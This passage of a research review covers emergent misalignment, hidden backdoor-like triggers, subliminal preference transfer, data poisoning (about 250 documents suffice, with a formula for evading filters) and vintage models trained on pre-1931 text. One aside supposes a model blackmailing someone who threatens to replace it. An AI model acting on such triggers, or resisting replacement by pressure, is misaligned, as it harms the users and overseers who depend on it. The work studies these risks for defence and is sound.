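Not everyone accepts the persona account. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misbehaviour is ordinary generalisation, and that it can be predicted from the model before fine-tuning. They measure how far a test prompt $q$ lies from the training data as

$$d(q) = 1 - \cos\big(h(q), \bar{h}_D\big)$$

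where $h(q)$ is the original model's internal activity on the prompt and $\bar{h}_D$ is its average activity on the prompts in the training set. The closer a prompt was to the training set, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted alignment scores from activity recorded before fine-tuning.

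The format of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also found that the internal direction linked to misalignment differed between models trained on advice and models trained on code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

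This is a good argument against a single "evil" direction that all such models share, but it is less strong against the weaker claim that fine-tuning strengthens traits the model already had. Wang and colleagues had themselves found that different datasets activated different sets of features.

A developer could use the distance measure to decide where to test most heavily. But it doesn't distinguish harmful datasets from harmless ones, because it depends only on the prompts, and the same prompts with good answers would give the same distances.

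### How good data can hide the damage

Mixing correct answers into a bad dataset does not always prevent misalignment. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of its answers that counted as misaligned to 0.1%.

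But their autoencoder had already shown the toxic persona becoming more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model still passed every behavioural test. Dubiński and colleagues later found that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chats, then asked the standard questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

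| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, code-like prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Ordinary prompts did not reveal the misalignment even when nine-tenths of the data was insecure code. Wang and colleagues did see misalignment on such prompts, probably because their good and bad examples looked alike. When all the bad examples are code and all the good ones are chats, a model can learn to behave differently in code than in chat.

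The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered general questions normally, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

In the classroom control, where the insecure code had a legitimate stated purpose, the trained GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test question came with a similar classroom explanation, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The original finding holds on ordinary prompts, but giving the model an innocent reason for bad answers doesn't make them safe to train on.

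Some developers use a related technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that calls for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable. In experiments, this reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour could return when a prompt contained the instruction, or sometimes a harmless one with similar wording.

Fine-tuning on good data afterwards removes most of the damage. After fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful chats, GPT-4o's rate with the code-like prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. A developer should therefore test a model with prompts in the style of each dataset it was trained on, as well as with general questions. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritise checking the correctness of data used near the end of training.

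### Preferences hidden in numbers

An expert reviewer can recognise insecure code, but may find nothing wrong with the data in subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as to love owls, then had it continue short lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls, the student often came to prefer owls too.

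Independent researchers have reproduced this with open-weight models but disagree about when it happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blamed the method of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 addition has only 8,192. Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all with full fine-tuning.

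Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced part of that result to the learning rate, or step size. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for all ranks, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly, so the transfer doesn't require LoRA, and developers can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent it when the synthetic dataset is large.

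Feng and colleagues think this happens because a student whose changes are kept simple tends to learn the hidden preference instead of memorising the sequences. Repeating a small dataset strengthened the transfer much less than adding new sequences did, which fits that explanation. Penalising large changes also strengthened the transfer. Other researchers have proposed holding a model close to its original state to prevent emergent misalignment, but doing so could make this kind of transfer stronger.

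The preference can also depend on context, much as misalignment did in the experiments with mixed data. Nief and colleagues trained one student with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when that prompt was present and 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

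### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer through numbers required the teacher and the student to start from the same model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and a small change $\delta$ gives the teacher its preference. For a prompt $x$, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

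$$\Delta = \eta J^\top J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

For any prompt, including a list of numbers, the student's step never points away from the teacher's change $\delta$ and usually points partly towards it. If $\delta$ increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will usually increase the student's preference for owls too. If the student starts from a different model than the teacher did, its parameters have no such relation to $\delta$, so there is no reason for its step to carry the preference.

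The proof covers one small step in which the student imitates the teacher's complete output, but real students take thousands of steps on sampled and filtered text. Also, a teacher that is only instructed to love owls has the same parameters as the student, so $\delta$ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply directly. One proposal is that such an instruction acts like a fixed push on the teacher's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) applied a push of this kind to the teacher and found that part of it reappeared in the student.

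The condition about the starting model now looks more like a strong tendency than a strict rule. Feng and colleagues found that number sequences produced weak transfer between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models is possible when prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

The main example is an experiment called phantom transfer. A teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary requests. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the country, using rules and a language model told what to look for. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when they were built on different models from the teacher. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which people and language models could often identify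 by reading them, so some signals that seem hidden are only hard to notice.

Choosing among existing texts can transfer a preference as well. Feng and colleagues describe a method that starts from a collection of prompts $p$, each with a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. With $\pi$ for the probability that the teacher assigns to an answer and $s$ for the instruction to love owls, each pair gets the score

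$$w = \left[\log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)}\right] - \left[\log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}\right]$$

A pair scores high when the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs came to favour owls, although the teacher hadn't written any of the text. This is a concern for developers, who often use language models to filter and rate data. But the researchers selected these pairs to transfer a preference, and an ordinary quality filter might not have the same effect.

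Reading the data may not reveal a problem, so a developer has more reason to check the model that wrote it. Using a teacher model from another family should reduce the risk, as when Qwen3 rewrote mathematical pages for Olmo 3. Fine-tuning a model on text from another version of the same model is riskier. The choice of writer can also matter for reasons visible in the text, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that it substantially affected what models learned from their documents about compassion.

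The developer should also train the student the way the final product will be trained before testing it, because the same data can have almost no effect under one set-up and a strong effect under another. Direct questions aren't enough for the test, because many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

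### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

Poisoning means deliberately planting harmful examples in training data. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes write gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison made up about 0.00016% of their tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

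In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data, both for a trigger that switched the model from English to German and for one that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests.

A filter that catches nearly everything may therefore be inadequate against an attacker who can plant enough documents. If a backdoor needs $k$ documents and the filter's recall on them is $R$, the attacker has to plant about

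$$N = \frac{k}{1 - R}$$

With $k = 250$ and a recall of 95%, an attacker would need to plant 5,000 poisoned documents. A recall of 99% raises the number to 25,000, which is still a tiny part of a corpus with hundreds of millions of documents. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula, so adding clean data wouldn't help. Developers also probably don't know their filter's recall on poisoned documents, because they haven't seen those documents.

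The result is less alarming for filters meant to keep out dangerous knowledge, because poisoned documents all teach the same simple rule, while the biology papers that a filter misses each contain different facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filters must have missed some hazardous text, yet their models scored at chance on the stricter of their two tests. Souly and colleagues' largest model is small by current standards, and 250 documents may not be enough for every kind of behaviour or for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

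Later training can weaken the effect of poisoning. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching trigger slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack without a trigger, in which text planted in public discussions made models favour one of two competing names. When the poison made up a fixed share of the tokens, its effect on pretrained models was about the same at every model size. After instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This is encouraging, but all these models are tiny, and instruction tuning is unlikely to remove the response to a trigger that never appears in the tuning data.

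Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. A developer can search the corpus for rare phrases that recur across unrelated pages, but many of the matches would be false alarms because web text is full of harmless repetition. Knowing where documents came from and limiting how many any one outsider can contribute would help more. These measures matter especially for fine-tuning data, where one contractor can more easily supply a few hundred examples. Checking every source is also more practical there because the dataset is smaller.

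## Language models trained only on old text

A developer can keep a subject out of the training data by using only text written before the subject existed, rather than trying to filter out every document about it. A corpus that ends in 1930 should contain nothing about computer viruses, chatbots or the testing of chatbots. Researchers call models trained on such a corpus "vintage" or historical language models. In practice, some modern information still gets into the corpus, and the models are much weaker than ones trained on the web.

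### talkie

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

talkie has a twin with the same architecture, trained with the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. talkie did about as well as its twin on language understanding and numeracy but worse on general knowledge. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap in general knowledge.

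Some of the remaining gap probably comes from scanning. There was no digital publishing in 1930, so all of talkie's text comes from scanned pages that a program converted into characters, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). Older OCR programs make many mistakes, and part of the model's training goes into learning to predict them. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, "emerald green" became "e^merald ^reen".

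In controlled experiments using the same texts and the same amount of computation, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The differences between talkie and its twin therefore reflect both what people wrote before 1931 and errors in transcribing it. Training a twin on web text with artificial scanning errors would help to separate the two effects.

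### Surprise at later events

To check how unfamiliar later history was to talkie, the team used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. They measured what they call surprisingness, in bits per byte:

$$\text{surprisingness} = -\frac{1}{B}\log_2 p_\theta(\text{description})$$

Here $B$ is the length of the description in bytes, which in English is about the number of letters and spaces. Surprisingness rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

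In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with descriptions of events from Wikipedia. talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. That difference makes a 60-character description of a later event about 270 million times less probable under the model. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise over the twentieth century, so descriptions of later events aren't simply harder to predict.

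This is good evidence that talkie lacks most modern knowledge, but we can infer little from it about whether a vintage model could forecast events. A model might give a low probability to a description of the Moon landing because of the word "astronaut", even if it gave a high probability to people reaching the Moon. Vocabulary alone can have a large effect. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and put old and new words into matched sentences. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the newer words than on the old ones.

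### Learning to program from examples

Researchers often can't tell whether a high benchmark score reflects ability or memory, because the questions or answers may have been in the training data. This problem is called contamination. A corpus that really ends in 1930 can't contain a test written in the 2020s, so a model trained on it can't have memorized the test.

Levine and colleagues used this to test whether models could learn to program without having read about digital computers. They put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples, then asked for solutions to problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. They compared vintage and modern models of several sizes. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked, which is a generous rule. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

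$$1 - (1 - p)^{100}$$

so a model that succeeds only 1% of the time would solve the problem with a probability of 63%.

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but they slowly improved with more training computation. Every correct answer they gave was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded text by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

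Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But a model that copied the example and occasionally altered a symbol might also find the answer in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the model made other single-character changes. The experiment shows that these models can adapt a few examples in an unfamiliar notation, though that is far from learning to program.

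### TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B

Luo and colleagues set an earlier cutoff for their model, TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters, and its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the corpus comes from books in Harvard Library's collections. The corpus was small for a model of this size, so the team went through it about 2.6 times during training.

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and guessing would score 25%. TypewriterLM scored 36.1% and talkie 49.8%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.55 billion parameters, scored 48.8%, about the same as talkie, which has more than eight times as many parameters.

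Modern tests may understate what vintage models can do. Removing HellaSwag questions about modern subjects made little difference, but changing the style of the questions had a larger effect. When Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite 2,048 questions in the prose style of about 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2% to 41.2%.

The team also tried to keep modern language out of post-training. They took every answer in the training examples from a historical passage $p$, and a program accepted an answer $y$ only if

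$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

where $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage and $A$ is a short list of function words, such as "the" and "thou". The program allowed for scanning errors and small differences in word endings. Claude wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for many more answers and had a language model filter the results, which left 287,860 pairs.

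TypewriterLM followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model whose post-training used answers written freely by modern models. However, the restriction on TypewriterLM's post-training covers only the wording of the answers. Modern models still helped write the questions and choose the question-answer pairs, and Feng and colleagues' experiment with owls showed that selection alone can transfer a preference.

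Economic historians in Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's knowledge of events after the period being studied. Similarly, a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed. Researchers can also compare models with cutoffs before and after an event to see what the extra years of text changed.

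### How modern information gets in

The most basic way modern information leaks into a corpus is through wrong dates. Library catalogues often list a journal under the year it began, so Luo and colleagues' filter let through later volumes of old series. TypewriterLM's training text was meant to end in 1913, but the model correctly dated Czechoslovakia's founding as a republic to 1918. The researchers traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model also generated a description of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the corpus included modern volumes of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

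Even a book with the right date may contain newer text. Editors add prefaces and footnotes to old works, libraries add stamps and catalogue entries, and scanning services add notices such as "Digitized by Google". A translation can also be much newer than the original.

Modern information can enter the training data during optical character recognition (OCR). OCR systems built on modern vision-language models make fewer mistakes than older programs, but Levine and colleagues found that these newer systems sometimes insert modern facts into the transcription. The team is developing its own OCR system for historical text.

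Post-training can add modern habits even if the corpus contains only old text. Levine and colleagues made talkie's first post-training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version of talkie answered in lists, like a modern chatbot.

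To look for leakage, Levine and colleagues used a classifier to search documents for anachronistic phrases and questioned the finished models. The classifier missed some text. One version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter model can produce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. The team reports no overall rate of leakage.

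Luo and colleagues did measure a rate, using their History-Event benchmark of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For the recall test, they kept the 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model could identify and date. They then used Gemini to judge whether each vintage model's answer added anything correct to the question's description of the event.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
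|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, large tuning set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, small tuning set | 1913 | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

When the judge also required the correct year, recall of later events fell to 0.1% or less, but recall of earlier events fell too, to 34.5% for talkie and at most 6.2% for TypewriterLM.

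A model that recalls little of its training text will also recall little of any later text that leaked in, so a low rate for later events doesn't prove that the corpus is clean. Dividing the rate for later events by the rate for earlier ones roughly corrects for this. The result is 1.7% for talkie and 3.0% for TypewriterLM with the larger tuning set, so TypewriterLM's stricter approach shows no clear advantage. These figures rest on only about nine events for talkie and about seven for TypewriterLM, and some of those may be lucky guesses.

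Kocur instead audited his Polish corpus before training. He searched for modern words, publishers' notices and mentions of later years, and checked where documents came from. The source check found 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions, and the catalogue's date field had flagged none of them. The search for later years also matched genuinely old documents, such as the terms of a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968. He estimates that post-1918 text in the part transcribed by people still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole corpus.

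None of these methods detects leaked attitudes well. Luo and colleagues point out that a model might pick up social values from after 1913 without being able to recall any later event.

### Imitating the writing of a period

A model with the right training cutoff can still be poor at writing like someone from the period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a setting, such as a history of education in India published in 1922 by an Indian nationalist. The tasks include filling in missing passages, writing dialogue for a fictional character and answering factual questions.

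The benchmark can score a model in two ways. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the real historical answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. In free writing, the model composes its own answer, and Claude compares it with the original and with weaker answers. The table gives both sets of scores, which aren't on the same scale.

| Model | Scoring | Missing passages | Period writing | Knowledge and inference |
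|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base version | Likelihood | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin | Likelihood | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Likelihood | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | Likelihood | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| talkie, chat version | Free writing | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Free writing | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

talkie's lead over its twin is the best evidence that the old corpus itself helped, since the two have the same architecture. Much of the advantage may be style. Underwood and colleagues note that modern models can score below chance on long answers because they find modern phrasing more probable. Fine-tuning Qwen on period text brought it close to talkie on missing passages, but not on period writing or knowledge.

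In free writing, talkie was far behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. The two models also differ in size and post-training, so this isn't a fair test of old text against new. talkie had trouble even following the instructions for filling a gap. But the result does show that a model can imitate a period well even if it knows what came later. Reasoning models could often recognise their own weak answers when shown them beside the originals, and Underwood and colleagues think this kind of self-criticism may lead to convincing historical chatbots. Even the best models exaggerate, for example by adding "thee" and "thou" where a nineteenth-century novelist wouldn't have.

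The commercial models could have memorised some of the source books, since the texts are public. To test this, the researchers removed names from 60 passages and asked four modern models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the high scores.

### What the models offer the study of AI

Experiments so far have shown that developers can train a usable model on old text, that it assigns low probability to descriptions of later events, and that it can solve a few very simple programming problems. The larger hopes are untested. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would be strong evidence that AI can produce new ideas, but only if the corpus contained no later physics, which even one misdated volume of a physics journal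 could introduce.

Vintage models might also help explain why models misbehave. The experiments on text about AI couldn't separate the influence of stories about dangerous machines from that of everything else people have written. Text from before 1931 contains no discussion of language models or of how developers test them. If a model trained only on that text still used blackmail when someone threatened to replace it, modern writing about AI could not be the cause. Older fiction could still be an influence, since *Frankenstein* appeared in 1818 and Karel Čapek's play about rebellious robots in 1920.

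Researchers would have to use a base model for this or find another post-training method, because talkie's chat version learned partly from Claude. The models may also be too weak to give a meaningful result in a long scenario. The Ukrainian technology site Highload reports in *Вінтажний чат-бот* that David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, wants to study how a model forms an idea of itself when it doesn't know what a language model is. But Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that he has also said talkie can't work out its own cutoff date.

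The talkie model also does not reliably recognise gaps in its knowledge. In a post also called *Introducing talkie*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking it for a drawing in SVG, a modern image format. It replied that someone had produced such a drawing in 1860. Rathi and Radford's filtered models similarly made up answers to medical questions.

Talkie and its modern twin, both available to download, may be the most useful product for interpretability. Researchers could look for features that appear in both models and features that depend on web data. Levine and colleagues raise the broader question of how much of what researchers know about language models is specific to models trained on web data. They haven't yet compared the two models' internal activity.

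### The prejudices of the period

A corpus from before 1931 leaves out modern knowledge but keeps the racism, sexism and antisemitism of its time. Kocur warns that his models reproduce antisemitic statements, and the developers of talkie and TypewriterLM warn of offensive output. Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical and methodological distortions in talkie, according to *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor. The headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist.

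Answers from a model trained only on old text can't establish what people in 1913 believed, because the model's prejudices aren't a representative sample of opinion at the time. Published writing came disproportionately from the elite, and Göttlich and colleagues repeat a warning that a model also reflects which documents survived and which ones libraries chose to digitise. TypewriterLM's corpus comes mostly from the United States and Britain.

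Exposure to these views can be useful in a controlled setting. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its judgements of morally contested situations. Those who used talkie became less inclined to think people were more moral in the past. The two models differ in many ways besides talkie's 1930 cutoff, so the researchers can't say how much of the change was due to the cutoff.

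The prejudices a model learns from old text would be a serious defect in a general assistant. Correcting them would require post-training on modern values, which would bring back some of the modern influence that the old corpus was meant to exclude.

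## Small, synthetic and open corpora that make models easier to study

A corpus that ends in 1930 still covers law, chemistry and cookery, and a model needs billions of parameters to learn much of it. Researchers who want to explain a model part by part have created corpora simple enough for a tiny model to learn. Others have published large corpora, so that anyone can search them for the source of something a model wrote.

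### Stories for three-year-olds

In 2023, language models with around 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few words of consistent English. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether such models failed because the language itself was too hard for them or because their training data covered too wide a range of facts.

Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Language models asked for many stories tend to repeat themselves, even with the randomness turned up, so they made a list of about 1,500 basic words. Each request named a random verb, noun and adjective from it to include, plus features such as dialogue or a bad ending. If the list had 500 words of each type, there would be 125 million combinations, far more than the roughly two million stories in the dataset.

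Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write several paragraphs of fluent, mostly grammatical English from these stories. Training usually took less than a day on one processor. Facts and reasoning required somewhat larger models. When a character asked her mother whether cows can fly, a model with 2.5 million parameters had the mother say yes, and one with 28 million had her say no.

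Eldan and Li also examined the attention heads in one of the models, which had a single layer and 16 heads, as it wrote about two children looking for a banana. Several heads carried information from a token a fixed distance back. Others depended on meaning. In one, "the" and "a" drew on the word "banana", and in another, most words drew on the children's names.

"TinyStories" ran 20 stories through a model with one million parameters and marked the tokens that activated each hidden unit most. The first two units in one layer responded to pronouns used as subjects and to actions. The unit with the highest activation in the whole model responded when a story introduced its main character. The first two units in a layer of the far larger GPT-2 XL had no apparent role.

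Eldan and Li call this evidence preliminary. They compared a handful of units in two models that differ in both size and corpus, so either could explain the difference. Some of GPT-2 XL's units may also have roles that never come up in children's stories.

### SimpleStories

TinyStories was repetitive despite the random words. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories. They also found duplicates, garbled characters and graphic violence, and the stories weren't labeled by topic.

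Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about two million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt specified a theme, topic, style and narrative device, and the first letter and part of speech of the opening word. The themes include betrayal, deception and cooperation, so that researchers can study how a small model represents ideas relevant to alignment. The most common four-word phrase in the English stories, "took a deep breath", has a frequency of only 7.5%.

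The smallest SimpleStories model has 1.25 million parameters, which is possible only with a small vocabulary, because a language model stores a list of numbers for every token. At 128 numbers per token, GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would need 6.4 million parameters, but the 4,096 tokens chosen for SimpleStories need about 0.5 million. With the same architecture, the new vocabulary also raised the coherence score of the model's stories, as judged by a language model, by 26.7 points out of 100. Some of the advantage over the TinyStories models therefore comes from the vocabulary rather than the training stories.

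To see how the corpora affect a model's parameters, Finke and colleagues trained a single-layer model on each. The design let them calculate directly from the parameters how strongly each token favours each possible next token. In both models, many strong pairs were pieces of one word, such as "decor" and "ations". The strongest pair in the TinyStories model was the start of a text followed by "once", and between 6% and 10% of that model's strongest pairs involved stray characters from encoding errors in the dataset.

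This is good evidence that faults in a corpus can visibly affect a model. It is weaker evidence for the team's claim that SimpleStories makes models more interpretable, because a memorised opening line is also easy to interpret. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good substitute for researchers' judgement of how easy a model is to work with.

The labels are a clearer advantage, since researchers can use them to train probes. In all but the smallest model, probes on the internal activity identified a story's labels better than GPT-4o-mini did by reading the story. The probes still reached about 40% of the best accuracy when the team replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones. Some of a probe's success can therefore come from the words in the input rather than from anything the model learned.

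### Reading novels through a model

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) used a small model to study the corpus it was trained on. They trained an eight-layer model on a tiny corpus of 7.6 million tokens, made up of 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. The model's sentences sound right for the period, but its longer passages drift off topic and contradict themselves.

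They fitted a sparse autoencoder to each layer, then ran 665 short prompts through the model. Each prompt had labels for one or more of 11 concepts, such as marriage, wealth and duty. For every feature and concept they calculated

$$\Delta P = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept present}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept absent})$$

and kept the pairs with a positive result. They assigned each feature to the concept it detected best, and to a second concept if it detected that one well enough.

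Layer 1 had only four selective features, while layer 7 had 147. Features in the deeper layers were more likely to mix concepts. Gender, family and marriage formed a connected group throughout the model. In the last layer, marriage had strong links to wealth and society but only a weak one to love. Mahran and Simbeck point out that this fits what literary scholars say about marriage in the period.

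However, some of these links probably come from the prompts. The prompt "His wife", for example, is labelled marriage, female and male, so a feature that responds to it will seem to connect all three. Most of the features were also weak detectors. Mahran and Simbeck accept that their choice of concepts shaped the results, but they did not compare their method with a simpler one. Counting which words appear together in the novels might have revealed the same themes without a model.

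### Whether findings from tiny models carry over

Methods developed on small models have carried over to larger ones better than findings about the small models' internals. Shilov and colleagues tried Selective Gradient Masking on children's stories before using it on Wikipedia, and Roland and colleagues later tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. Eldan and Li found that their tiny models followed some of the same regularities as large ones, such as the trade-off between model size and training length.

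A circuit is a group of components that together perform one task. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes TinyStories as suitable for studying simple circuits, such as one that works out who receives something in a sentence, but says highly intricate ones are unlikely to form. A model trained only on children's stories has nothing from which to learn features for computer code or for being tested by its developers. Findings about how a SimpleStories model represents betrayal are therefore, at best, hypotheses about how a large model might represent it.

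### What happens to features when a model trains on its own text

GPT-4o-mini wrote SimpleStories from prompts designed to produce variety. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly trains on text it writes without such prompts.

The experiment started with two open-weight models, Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Each model generated about 5.1 million tokens and trained on them, and the resulting model did the same, for five generations. A control copy trained on the same amount of new human text in each generation, to separate the effect of synthetic data from that of more training.

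The models got worse at predicting real text. Perplexity measures how many equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between. After five generations, it was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

The original models' sparse autoencoders became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations of each new generation trained on synthetic text. In Gemma, an early layer barely changed, but a late one changed a great deal. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on the new activations fixed most of the problem in both models.

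In Pythia, it did not fix the features themselves. Probes that used only the one or two most informative features still did worse than in the control, while probes that used all the features did about as well. The information was still there but spread across more features, which makes it harder for a person to find.

A simplified autoencoder shows how this can happen. Suppose it turns the model's activity $h$ into features $z = W^\top h$ and rebuilds the activity as $Wz$. If $Q$ is a rotation and $W$ becomes $WQ$, the rebuilt activity is exactly the same, because

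$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

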